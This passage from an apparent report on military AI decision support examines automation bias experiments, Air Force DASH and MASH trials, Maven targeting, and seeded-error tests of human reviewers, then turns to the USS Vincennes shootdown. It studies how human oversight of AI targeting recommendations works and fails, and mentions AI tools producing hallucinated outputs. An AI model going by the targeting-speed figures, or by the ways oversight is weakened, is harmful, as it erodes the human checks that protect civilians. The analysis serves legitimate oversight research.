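The robot seems to have been about as persuasive as the human adviser. But the groups were so small that the true rates could plausibly differ by about 25 percentage points in either direction. All the cadets received the two pieces of advice in the same order, and no group answered three times without advice. Some cadets may have changed their choice because they thought again or guessed what the researchers wanted.

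These cadets moved towards the advice much more readily than the West Point cadets followed wrong identifications. The difference probably comes more from the tasks than from the cadets. A cadet can compare a picture of an aircraft with a guide and see that the adviser is wrong, but cannot look up how many soldiers should die to save a civilian. These cadets were also given a reason for the advice, fewer deaths in total, and changing one's mind for a reason is not necessarily a mistake. The result matters to a commander weighing civilian harm mainly because so many cadets reversed their decisions when the adviser reversed its advice. If a system presents only one side of a trade-off, the commander's decision may depend on which side its designers chose. Tossell and colleagues recommend showing the competing values together.

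### Knowledge of AI and claims about testing

The evidence that knowledge of AI reduces automation bias is mixed, though governments often propose training as the remedy. Horowitz and Kahn scored participants on what they knew about AI, how familiar they were with it and how much they had used it. People with the lowest scores had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 per cent in the middle of the range and fell to 16 per cent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this curve to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know.

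If the curve is right, a short course could do harm by moving people from ignorance to misplaced confidence. But the researchers did not assign knowledge at random, so people with high scores may also have differed in education, profession or patience. Only 25 of about 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly, so the top of the curve is based on very few people. The curve also counts every change of answer, whether it helped or harmed. More direct evidence comes from people who were unsure of their own ability. The share of their decisions about when to follow the advice that were correct rose with their background in AI, from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent.

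The West Point results complicate this. The cadets knew more about AI than the public, and 14 per cent of them answered both quiz questions correctly. Yet when Kahn and colleagues analysed who had followed wrong advice, background in AI made no detectable difference. The two findings can both be true, because the earlier one concerns all changes of answer among adults of every age, while the later one concerns only harmful changes among young people with a university education. Still, the later result makes it hard to attribute the cadets' resistance to their knowledge of AI. Their skill at the task, selection by the academy or wider military training could explain it.

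The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in training. Among comparable members of the public, the description made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, because people ought to rely more on a system that has passed its tests.

That is sensible as a general habit, but in this experiment the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one. The cadets were relying on the label, which helps only if the label is accurate. Officers in a headquarters might similarly be told in a briefing that a system performed well in trials. If those trials took place in open desert and the system is now used in a crowded town, officers with the cadets' habit may accept more of its mistakes because of the briefing.

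### Time pressure and explanations

Time pressure is one of the most common worries about decision support, but these experiments provide little evidence about its separate effect. In the nine-country study, the share of answers people changed after AI advice was about 3.5 percentage points higher in the harder rounds. Those rounds had less time and better-hidden features, and they always came after the easier ones, so the increase could have come from haste, poorer evidence or fatigue.

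People can also rely too much on a machine when they are not rushed. The drone participants could look at the final image for as long as they liked, and they still deferred to the machine in most disagreements. Extra time was of little use because the image no longer carried the information they needed. An extra half-hour helps someone reviewing a nomination if she can open the original images, look for a second source or telephone somebody who knows the district, but it may not help if she has only the score.

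Explanations might help with this by giving the reviewer something to examine. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) tested several kinds of explanation in a simulation of a hospital during a pandemic. Health professionals had to send patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home, with too few beds and too little time. The work resembled targeting in that people made life-and-death decisions under pressure with software to help them.

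The participants worked under three arrangements. In the first, the software advised and the person made every decision. In the second, the software made the routine decisions and passed the morally difficult ones to the person. In the third, the software made every decision using preferences the person had stated beforehand, while the person supervised. The software could explain its level of confidence, which facts about a patient had influenced the result, or the reasons for choosing one option over another.

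The professionals made little use of the explanations during the task but afterwards called them useful. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that time pressure or too much trust in the software may be the reason. Their study was exploratory and relied on interviews and participants thinking aloud, so it did not compare error rates with and without explanations. It does show that asking users whether they value a feature could be misleading, since a developer who relied on the interviews would have kept the explanations and assumed that people read them.

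The professionals also felt less in control and less responsible when the consequences of a decision emerged much later instead of soon afterwards. Such consequences can be hard to foresee, as the third arrangement shows. The software gave each patient 3, 2 or 1 points for severe, average or mild symptoms. It then added or subtracted a quarter of a point for each of the participant's four stated preferences, on age, profession, gender and family. A patient with 2.5 points or more qualified for intensive care.

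Suppose a participant had stated all four preferences. A severely ill patient who matched none of them would score 3 − 1 = 2 and go to the ordinary ward. A patient with average symptoms who matched all four would score 2 + 1 = 3 and qualify for intensive care. A participant could easily answer the four questions without realising that the answers together could outweigh the severity of an illness. A commander who sets priorities for targeting software faces a similar difficulty, and she may not learn the effect of her settings for weeks.

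The experiment described earlier supports the same conclusion, since people overrode wrong advice about equally often with and without written explanations. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective methods for countering automation bias through design make people think critically about an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or demand too much effort can make misplaced trust more likely. For the warehouse, an explanation with the night the lorries came and where to find the footage would therefore help the analyst more than one stating that "vehicle activity" had raised the score.

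All these experiments used advice that the researchers had fixed in advance or produced by simple rules, and participants could not argue with it. A language model can answer a follow-up question with new reasons. These could help an analyst find the weak point in a nomination, or they could lead her to drop a correct objection. Experiments with fixed recommendations cannot show which effect would be stronger.

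### Deciding first and answering for the decision

Asking people to decide before they see the advice makes them look at the evidence for themselves, but it is not enough to protect them from bad advice. Participants in the aircraft, drone and moral experiments all decided first, and many still changed their minds after they saw the advice.

Deciding before seeing the advice may still help. None of the three research teams had a comparison group that saw the advice immediately, so nobody can say how much worse such a group would have done. The quality of the first decision probably also matters. A participant who is only half sure which symbol she saw has little reason to keep her answer when a confident robot disagrees, but an analyst who has written down that the lorries belong to a grocer has a specific fact to weigh against the software's advice.

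Holbrook and colleagues propose stronger versions of this remedy, in which software requires a period of deliberation before showing its recommendation, or shows it only when the user asks. They cite work by Buçinca and colleagues in which such "cognitive forcing" reduced over-trust when people were planning healthy meals. Planning meals is very different from deciding on air strikes, but a military test would be simple to arrange. Researchers could give the same files to three groups of analysts, showing the advice to the first immediately, to the second after they had written down their own judgement, and to the third only on request. If the groups differed in how many wrong nominations they approved, the likely cause would be the timing of the advice.

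These experiments provide even less evidence about the effect of accountability, because none compared people who had to answer for their decisions with people who did not. The West Point cadets received credit for finishing the survey, whatever they answered. Kahn and colleagues suggest that cadets have an incentive to use AI well because they expect to rely on it in combat, but did not test this.

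The drone experiments indirectly suggest that caring about the result does not make up for missing information. The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. The imagined stakes evidently mattered to participants, who were less willing to abandon a "civilian" identification than an "enemy" one, but they still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed.

Accountability might even increase reliance on a machine if people must do more to justify rejecting its advice than following it. Suppose a reviewer must write a page to justify each rejection but can approve a nomination with one click. She risks awkward questions if she rejects a nomination that the software rated highly, but she can point to the score if an approved strike goes wrong. An experiment on accountability should therefore at least compare a rule that reviewers justify only their rejections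 with a rule that they justify every decision.

### Surveys of officers and the public

Surveys are cheaper than experiments and reach more people, but they measure only attitudes. According to Kahn and colleagues, surveys of American military personnel by Paul Lushenko, one of them with Robert Sparrow, found respondents who trusted AI in principle but were conservative about its proper use and oversight. The West Point cadets had similarly mixed views. They were more likely than the public to see benefits in AI and to find it exciting, but also more doubtful about its accuracy. Among the public, people who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among the cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 7.

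In the West Point analysis, self-reported trust in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. Horowitz and Kahn, with a much larger sample, found that trust was related to changes of answer, but the relation was uneven and their analysis counted good and bad changes together.

Several cadets with the robot adviser wrote that a machine had no moral authority, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Cadets with a human adviser did not question their adviser's basic capacity for moral reasoning, yet the two groups changed their choices at almost the same rate. This shows that a group can voice more suspicion of machines without being any harder for a machine to influence. It does not prove that any individual cadet acted against their stated view, because the cadets who expressed distrust may not have been the ones who changed their choices.

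In *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch report the broadest recent survey of the public. In January 2026 they asked 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States to rate six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale of appropriateness. The uses ranged from finding enemy supply routes in satellite images to running a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

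In every country, people rated non-lethal uses as more appropriate than lethal ones and rated the fully autonomous lethal system lowest, but its average fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. People were generally more accepting of software that identifies potential targets for future air strikes and software that suggests attack options during combat, the two lethal uses closest to decision support.

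Belief that AI benefits society was the strongest predictor of support for military AI. Each extra point on that scale went with 0.45 points more support, compared with 0.17 for hawkish views on the use of force. People who saw greater risks in AI were, unexpectedly, also slightly more supportive. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents may think their country needs AI because it is dangerous. Principled opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions went with lower support for the fully autonomous system but was almost unrelated to support for the six uses taken together.

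These answers show that many people distinguish between a machine that recommends and a machine that kills by itself. They reveal much less about what kind of human review people would accept. The question about air strikes mentioned AI that identifies potential targets, but not who would check them, for how long or with what information. When rating the same sentence, one respondent may have imagined an analyst spending half an hour with the original images, and another a ten-second approval. The survey also did not cover countries at war such as Ukraine, whose people might answer differently.

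Surveys of officers are also limited because they measure attitudes to AI in general, which may not match how officers treat a particular output at work. An officer answering a survey can take her time and may consider how a responsible officer ought to answer. At a console, she has to judge one output on the evidence available, with more files waiting. An analyst who says he trusts the software may still check every image because his unit requires it, while one who says she distrusts it may approve a nomination because she has forty more to finish before the shift ends. Using their survey answers to rank how carefully they review would wrongly place the second analyst above the first.

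An anonymous survey could still help an assessor with questions about working conditions, such as whether reviewers think their superiors would resent a rejection.

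## Military trials and test methods

Armed forces can test trained staff on realistic tasks while other work is waiting, which an online survey cannot do. The US Air Force has run some of the most widely reported trials of this kind. Its published results mainly cover how many plans people and machines produce and how quickly, and include little on whether people catch a machine's mistakes.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

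In 2025 the Air Force held three two-week experiments in Las Vegas called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Many of the participants were air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a control post. Software teams from companies and the Air Force built AI tools for them and revised the tools as the battle managers gave feedback. Each experiment covered a small part of the work. DASH 2, for example, started with a target that had already been identified and dealt only with the choice of weapon.

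Almost all the figures come from the Air Force. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force public affairs article, describes DASH 3, and the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) covers DASH 2. Trade press reports add interviews. The main ones are Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*, on DASH 1, and DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), on DASH 2. The DefenseScoop reporter watched part of DASH 2.

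| | DASH 1 | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide which actions are possible against a unit or object | Match a weapon to an identified target | Build a whole course of action, with routes, timing and support |
| Operators | American and Canadian | American | American, Canadian and British |
| Speed with AI | 7 times faster | 16 times faster | Up to 90% faster; people took about 19 minutes |
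| Quantity with AI | 3 times as many valid solutions | 30 times as many options | No figure |
| Errors | Machines on par with people | Machines on par with people | Best tool 97% valid, people 48% valid |
| Reported by | Breaking Defense | DefenseScoop | Henley |

The most striking result is the 97 per cent against 48 per cent in DASH 3. Plans counted if they were "viable and tactically valid", but Henley does not define these words or give the number of plans. The percentages are less precise if there were few plans. If people produced 25 plans and 12 were valid, for example, the 95 per cent confidence interval (a range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result) would run from about 28 to 69 per cent.

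The comparison also sets the best of several tools against people in general. The top score in any contest is likely to be partly due to luck, so it tends to overstate the performer's ability. Comparing the average tool with the average crew would have been fairer.

Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiments, gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately took operators outside their normal training and put them under stress. People and machines received the same 20 or so pages of documents, including tables of missile and jammer performance, and people forgot or misremembered some of it under pressure. The company behind the best tool had tidied every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The 48 per cent figure is therefore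 a poor guide to how officers plan familiar missions with their usual data. The result is better evidence that software helps when people must absorb many unfamiliar details quickly.

In DASH 1, the staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it, so some of the seven-fold gain may have come from practice. The organisers could have separated the effect of practice from that of AI by having half the crews start with AI.

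The speed figures for DASH 2 do not agree. Ohlund spoke of a sixteen-fold gain. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that led the experiment, told The War Zone that the software took about eight seconds and the operators 16 minutes, a factor of 120 (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*). He also said that the software produced 10 options and the operators three, far short of a thirty-fold increase. The officers may have timed different parts of the task or counted options differently, but this cannot be checked without a published method.

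None of the three accounts gives the most useful figure for judging human involvement, which is the share of valid plans among those that people chose with the machine's help. If the crews in DASH 3 had used the tool that scored 97 per cent, and 97 per cent of their final plans had been valid, their review would have brought no net improvement. If 99 per cent had been valid, their review would have cut the number of bad plans by two-thirds. The Department of War says the final demonstrations in DASH 2 compared people working alone with people working with machines, but it did not publish separate scores for the two groups.

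### Six thousand solutions in an hour

In DASH 2, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 solutions per problem, or one every 0.6 seconds. A person who spent 30 seconds on each solution could examine 120 in an hour, or 2 per cent of one tool's output, and would need 50 hours to examine all 6,000.

Nobody needs to examine all 6,000 options, because the crew carries out only one or a few plans for each target, and many options probably differ only in which aircraft carries the weapon. With twenty problems in an hour, the battle manager has three minutes for each. If she compares only the top five options, she has 36 seconds per option and never sees the other 295. In that case, most options are eliminated by the software's ranking, which Ohlund said was based on the commander's intent and the evolving situation.

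A ranked list protects people from overload only if its top entries are sound, and some solutions in DASH 2 were not. Claude gave the example of pairing a target with a weapon that has an infrared sensor when cloud would block the sensor. One company's recommendations were valid about 70 per cent of the time. If valid and invalid options had been ranked at random, all five top entries would have been valid for only about one problem in six (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). A test of human involvement should therefore include problems in which the top option is unusable, to show whether people reject a bad recommendation, and problems in which the best option is far down the list, to show whether they look beyond the options first shown to them.

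The Air Force uses "in the loop" and "on the loop" in its own way. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund describes a human in the loop as someone who takes part in creating the decision. With a human on the loop, he says, the computer makes, sorts and orders all the recommendations, and the person makes "some final decisions". By the more usual definition, that person would still be "in the loop", and "on the loop" would describe a supervisor who can interrupt a machine that acts by itself. An assessor needs to check which meaning applies when a system is said to keep a human in the loop.

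### Three tools in a row

In May 2026 the Air Force linked the three functions in an experiment called MASH. One tool recommended what could be done about a target, another ranked the means of doing it, and a third added supporting aircraft and other help. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes a captain who said his team could finish five or six taskings in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. His account is an impression, not a measurement, and the team had practiced for a week in between. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that analysis of the data was "ongoing" but that early trends showed much faster decisions.

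When tools are linked, errors can cascade through the system, a risk that Pavlin raised. If three tools make independent errors and any error spoils the plan, tools that are each right 97 per cent of the time will produce sound plans about 91 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent each, the figure falls to 73 per cent. A reviewer who sees only the finished plan may find it hard to tell that an error occurred two steps earlier.

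The operators in MASH also served as expert evaluators, looking for faults in the software's logic while the developers sat directly behind them. This is a good way to improve a tool quickly, but it makes the operators unusual users. They have seen the tool fail and helped to repair it, whereas an officer who receives it a year later may know only that it passed its trials. An assessor should also test people who had no part in the design.

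Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later Air Force DASH. Software from the Air Force Research Laboratory showed crews and companies measurements of each run as it happened. Henley mentions quantitative data and observations of the operators but gives no speed or error figures.

### The XVIII Airborne Corps

The American army's XVIII Airborne Corps has practised targeting with AI since 2020 in exercises called Scarlet Dragon. According to MeriTalk (2024), the exercises began as practice in using software to find potential targets and send them digitally to the unit that would fire. They became the testing ground for the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that combines sensor data, highlights possible targets and carries each request through the chain of command. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that American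 forces later used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first day of the war with Iran.

For *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) interviewed people involved and watched one of the development exercises. Scarlet Dragon exercises start with simple simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Probasco reports that the corps, using about 20 people, matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, which many regard as the most efficient in American history and which had more than 2,000 staff.

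This is a large gain in efficiency, but a smaller staff also means fewer people who might notice a mistake. Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour. If each decision needed only one of the 20 people, that person would have 72 seconds for it. If an analyst and a commander both had to consider it, each would have 36 seconds. The army also counts dismissing a target as a decision, and dismissing an empty field takes very little time, so a headquarters might reach the figure while spending longer on difficult cases. An assessor would therefore need to know the time spent on each kind of case, not just the average.

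The exercises also produced a little evidence about the quality of involvement. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it. They evidently knew the tool well enough to see it failing, but this example does not show how many faults they missed. The organisers of an exercise know where they put the practice targets, so they could count the faults users missed as well as those they found.

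British operators took part in DASH 3, and NATO members joined a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023. Henley does not report the British results separately, so readers cannot use them to tell whether differences in national training change how people use the same tool.

### Instruments for observing the person

Researchers from the Air Force Research Laboratory collected data on workload and teamwork during DASH 2, but the Department of War published only the general conclusion that AI can speed up decisions while people remain at the centre. Several established instruments from psychology and engineering could support a more specific conclusion.

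A situation-awareness probe tests what a person knows while working. In the best-known version, developed by the engineer Mica Endsley, the researcher freezes the simulation at an unexpected moment, blanks the screens and asks questions with right answers. Some concern what is there ("Where is the nearest clinic?"), some what it means ("Which of these buildings is protected?") and some what will happen next ("Where will the convoy be in five minutes?"). The researcher then compares the answers with the simulation's record. The probe measures knowledge, which is one part of the quality of involvement. It does not measure extent, and an officer could answer every question correctly and still feel unable to refuse a strike. The freeze also interrupts the task, and people who have been asked about clinics will look for clinics afterwards. Some researchers therefore ask questions while the task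 continues and time the answers.

People use workload scales to rate how hard a task was. The most common scale, NASA's Task Load Index, has six ratings: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well the person thinks they did. These ratings measure neither the extent nor the quality of human involvement. A reviewer may report a light workload because the software has gathered everything she needs, or because she has stopped checking. The ratings become useful when compared with a record of errors. If reviewers miss twice as many mistakes in the runs they rate as most rushed, the headquarters has some evidence of how many files it can give them.

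Trust questionnaires also measure neither the quality nor the extent of human involvement. They typically ask people how far they agree that a system is reliable or that they are wary of it. Henley describes growing trust as a success of DASH 3 and quotes an officer who found that some of the tool's outputs were "about 80% solutions", which increased her trust. Whether her trust should have increased depends on whether she could recognise the missing 20 per cent. Distrust can be just as hard to interpret. The War Zone describes an earlier test of AI assistants in fighter jets in which a pilot switched his off before it could help because he was convinced that it would endanger him. It would be better to ask people how many of the next 20 recommendations will be wrong. An assessor could then compare each estimate with the result to find out whether the person knows the tool's limits, which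 is part of quality.

Eye trackers and click logs record what reviewers do, such as opening the original image, comparing two options or spending four minutes on a file. These records measure the extent of a reviewer's involvement at that step, but they give only indirect evidence of its quality, because she may look straight at a clinic in the image and not recognise it. An action missing from the record is more informative. If only the original image showed the clinic and she never opened it, she cannot have found the clinic by her own checking. Reviewers who know that their superiors count clicks may open every image for a second, so the records are most reliable when nobody uses them to reward or punish reviewers.

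### Seeded errors

Seeded errors are the most direct measure of quality. The tester places a known mistake in an exercise and records whether the reviewer finds it. In the warehouse case, the tester could attach an image from the wrong week, enter one informant's report twice as if two people had given it, or remove the mark from the clinic next door. Removing the mark would test whether the reviewer notices something the machine has not flagged, which the aircraft experiment with the West Point cadets could not test.

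For the result to be meaningful, the planted errors should resemble those the software really makes, since anyone would notice a school in the middle of the sea. They should also be rare, because people search harder when they expect a mistake in every second file than when they expect one in fifty. The test must include correct files so that the tester can also count false alarms. Reviewers should be able to record a doubt without rejecting the file.

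Suppose a reviewer finds every one of 300 seeded errors. Her true miss rate, p, could still be above zero. If the errors are independent, the chance of a perfect result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a reviewer catches all n errors in a test, the 95 per cent upper bound on the reviewer's miss rate is approximately 3/n. The bound is 0.99 per cent for n = 300 and 0.0998 per cent for n = 3,000. A reviewer who missed 1 per cent of errors or more would therefore have had less than a 5 per cent chance of catching all 300.

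If a reviewer finds 299 of 300 errors, the upper bound on the miss rate rises to about 1.6 per cent. The tester would then need 473 errors in total, with no further miss, to bring the bound back to 1 per cent. Many good reviewers would also fail the test. Someone whose true miss rate is one error in 200, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of finding all 300.

Such a result would be exceptional. Wrong advice misled the West Point cadets in about 8 per cent of the cases where they received it. At that rate, a reviewer would miss about 25 of 300 errors, and the confidence interval for the miss rate would be roughly 6 to 12 per cent. A test with 300 errors can therefore reveal a problem of this size, but many more cases are needed to show that a problem is almost absent.

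If one file in 20 contains a seeded error, a test with 300 errors requires 6,000 files. At half an hour per file, reviewing them would take 3,000 hours, or seven and a half weeks for ten reviewers working 40 hours a week. A test with 3,000 errors would take the same ten reviewers almost a year and a half.

Testing ten reviewers on 30 errors each also gives weaker evidence than 300 independent trials, because one person's results tend to be similar. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of errors per reviewer and ρ measures how similar one reviewer's results are. With m = 30 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.9, so the 300 errors are equivalent to about 77 independent trials and the bound rises to roughly 4 per cent. Repeating one kind of error has a similar effect, because 300 out-of-date photographs mostly test whether reviewers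 check dates.

### Proving 99.9 per cent

Pavlin, the Thales scientist on the 2023 panel, said that developers would have to test a system in almost all possible situations to show properly that it is correct in 99.9 per cent of cases. The formula requires only 3,000 trials without an error because it assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the system will meet in use. Nobody can draw such a sample from a future war. Woodcock also records a warning from van Diggelen, the TNO researcher, that a tester does not know how the context may change and that people in the loop can cause unforeseen situations.

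Having a reviewer somewhat reduces the amount of testing needed. If the software gets 10 per cent of nominations wrong and reviewers miss no more than 1 per cent of those errors, then at most 0.1 per cent of all nominations are both wrong and approved. In theory, a test with 300 seeded errors can therefore replace one that would otherwise need 3,000 cases. But this works only if reviewers catch the software's real errors as often as the seeded ones, and the real errors include kinds that no tester thought to seed.

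Changed conditions weaken the result for the same reason. The tests might cover only open country in clear weather, where reviewers miss 1 per cent of errors. If one error in ten in the next campaign arises in a crowded town under cloud, where reviewers miss 20 per cent, the overall miss rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9 per cent, nearly three times the rate in the tests. Weather has already caused problems in the American trials, for Scarlet Dragon's algorithm and for the weapon choices in DASH 2. The DASH 3 simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers introduced it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The 97 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of how that tool would perform in bad weather.

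The same calculation applies to Ohlund's statement that his team observed no hallucinations (outputs that the AI had made up). If the team checked 100 outputs, the true rate could be as high as 3 per cent. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports how many the team checked.

A software update changes the errors the software makes. In DASH 2, one correction to an algorithm would have raised a company's share of valid recommendations from about 70 to more than 90 per cent. Users would probably have become less vigilant, and the remaining errors might have been harder to spot. A reviewer's score with the old version would therefore be a poor predictor of her score with the new one. Scarlet Dragon's developers released a new version every 90 days. The test with 300 errors would take more than half of that time, and the software would change at least five times before the test with 3,000 errors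 was over.

Testers can keep a bank of seeded errors and repeat a smaller set after each update, adding new errors that reflect the latest faults. A set of 60 gives a bound of only about 5 per cent, but it would reveal a sharp decline. Armed forces traditionally test software and its users separately. Van Diggelen recommended combining these tests and measuring how people learn to work with a system over time.

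### Designing the screen

Trials with seeded errors can also resolve disagreements about interface design, where much of the guidance still rests on expert judgement. Van Diggelen described two ways to present advice: showing only the action with the highest score, or showing several actions with the advantages and drawbacks of each. He thought the second would make users more critical. He would let software calculate quantities such as the safety of troops or the chance of success, but leave the choice between them to the commander. Pavlin added that developers were trying to build in warnings for when a system might be less reliable than usual.

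These suggestions are sensible, and a fairly small trial could test them. Suppose one group of analysts works with a single recommendation and another with several options, and each group faces 200 independent seeded errors. If the first group misses 30 and the second 16, the difference is 7 percentage points, with a confidence interval of about 1 to 13. This would be reasonable evidence for the second design, and it would require far fewer cases than certifying either group as nearly perfect. Users' own opinions would be a poor substitute for such a trial, as they were with the explanations in the hospital simulation. DefenseScoop reports that the software in DASH 2 often gave reasons for its rankings and that this made battle managers more confident, but greater confidence helps only if the rankings are reliable.

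Features that make a system simpler or more secure can also hide information its users need. In MASH, the Air Force Research Laboratory gave users the same interface whichever company's software was running. They had less to learn, but a battle manager who knew that one company's tool handled cloud badly might not realise she was using it. The display could name the tool and its version. Maven adjusts what each person sees to their role and security clearance. This protects secrets and lets allies share the system, but an analyst who has access to only one of two reports cannot check whether both came from the same informant. The screen could at least show that information has been withheld and whom to ask about it.

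## Inquiries into the USS Vincennes and Patriot shootings

Unlike testers, who know which errors they planted in an exercise, investigators of a real shooting must work out what happened from records and testimony. Two older cases show how much they can establish. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 2003 Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American jet during the invasion of Iraq. The cruiser and the batteries used much older technology than today's AI-based decision support, but their crews also had to judge a target that a computer was tracking for them.

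### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

Iran Air flight 655 left Bandar Abbas for Dubai on 3 July 1988, 27 minutes late, with some 290 people on board. Iranian fighter jets also used the airport. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the airliner's route. About seven minutes after the ship's radar detected the airliner, two of the ship's missiles hit it, killing everyone on board.

The main official account is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), from an inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. His team had data tapes from Aegis, the combat system that linked the ship's radar, computers and missiles. Engineers extracted the airliner's position, altitude and speed second by second, and many of the operators' button presses. The team compared this record with the crew's testimony.

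| Time (GMT) | Recorded on the tapes | Reported or done by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft appears 47 nautical miles away | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 6,160 feet, 34 miles away | An operator reports the identification code of an F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 7,000 feet, 29 miles away | The captain's air-warfare adviser tells headquarters that the ship will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; another officer says it may be an airliner |
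| 06:52 | 10,000 feet, 20 miles away | The captain holds his fire |
| 06:53 | 11,230 feet, 16 miles away | The adviser hears that the aircraft is descending; the captain decides to fire |
| 06:54 | 12,950 feet, 10 miles away | The missiles leave the ship |

The airliner climbed until the missile hit it. A report from the ship after the shooting described it as descending at 7,800 feet, with a speed of 445 knots, although the recorded speed was about 385. Several of the crew remembered seeing an altitude near 7,800 feet before or during the launch. One of them testified, "That, I haven't been able to get out of my mind." Fogarty traced another man's memory of the figure to a real reading from 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the airliner passed through 7,800 feet as it fell into the sea.

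Without the tapes, the agreement of several sincere witnesses would have been strong evidence of a dive. The first official account was wrong in the same way. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially said the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles an hour. The ship's mistaken figure of 445 knots is about 512 miles an hour, so Crowe was probably relying on the crew's report.

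The crew also had the correct altitudes at the time. Their radio warnings to the aircraft gave its altitude as 4,000, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 feet, which all match the tapes.

### Display, expectation and stress

The mistaken identification began with a reply from a transponder, a device that answers radio queries with a code. The airliner answered only in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use, but the operator responsible for identification saw a code in Mode II, which is a military mode. The crew associated that code with Iranian F-14s. The operator had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, but his query stayed on the area around the airfield instead of following the plane. A military aircraft on the ground there probably answered, and unusual atmospheric conditions could have carried its signal to the ship.

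The false reports that the aircraft was descending are harder to explain. They came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, who called out data on the aircraft over an internal voice circuit. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the hearings had closed, raised the possibility of "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced that an attack is coming unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit. Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that someone had confused altitude with range.

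Some details fit well with the simpler explanation, that the coordinator misread range as altitude. He reported a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, which is what a range falling from 11 to 10 to 9 miles would look like if he took miles for thousands of feet. He also remembered an altitude of 10,000 feet at 10 miles. Both explanations could be true, since someone who expects a dive is less likely to notice that he has read the wrong number. But better training for stress would not necessarily prevent people from misreading a confusing display.

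The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of an operation over the American holiday weekend. During the previous month, American ships in the region had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. More than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week, so these challenges were a poor guide to how common airliners were.

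The gunfight added to the strain. One of the ship's guns jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to aim the other that books and equipment fell from the consoles. The large screens used by Captain Will Rogers and his senior officers could not show altitude in real time, so someone had to select an aircraft and read its altitude on a smaller display. One screen also showed the 20-mile-wide air corridor as a single line. Rogers thought the airliner's position unusual, although it was about three miles from the centre, well inside the corridor.

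Rogers was watching the gunboats and relied on his adviser's spoken reports about the aircraft. The adviser's console showed the altitude, but he testified that he "reacted to people" he had worked with and considered reliable. This is nearly the opposite of automation bias, because the crew believed one another when the machine's main record contradicted them.

The extent of human involvement was large, since people identified the aircraft, warned it, assessed it and turned the firing key. The quality was poor, because nobody corrected the false reports in the 3 minutes and 40 seconds between Rogers first learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, also tracked the aircraft. The frigate's captain judged the aircraft harmless, partly because it was emitting no fighter radar signals. His decision was easier, since the aircraft was not heading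 for his ship.

### Disputes that the tapes did not settle

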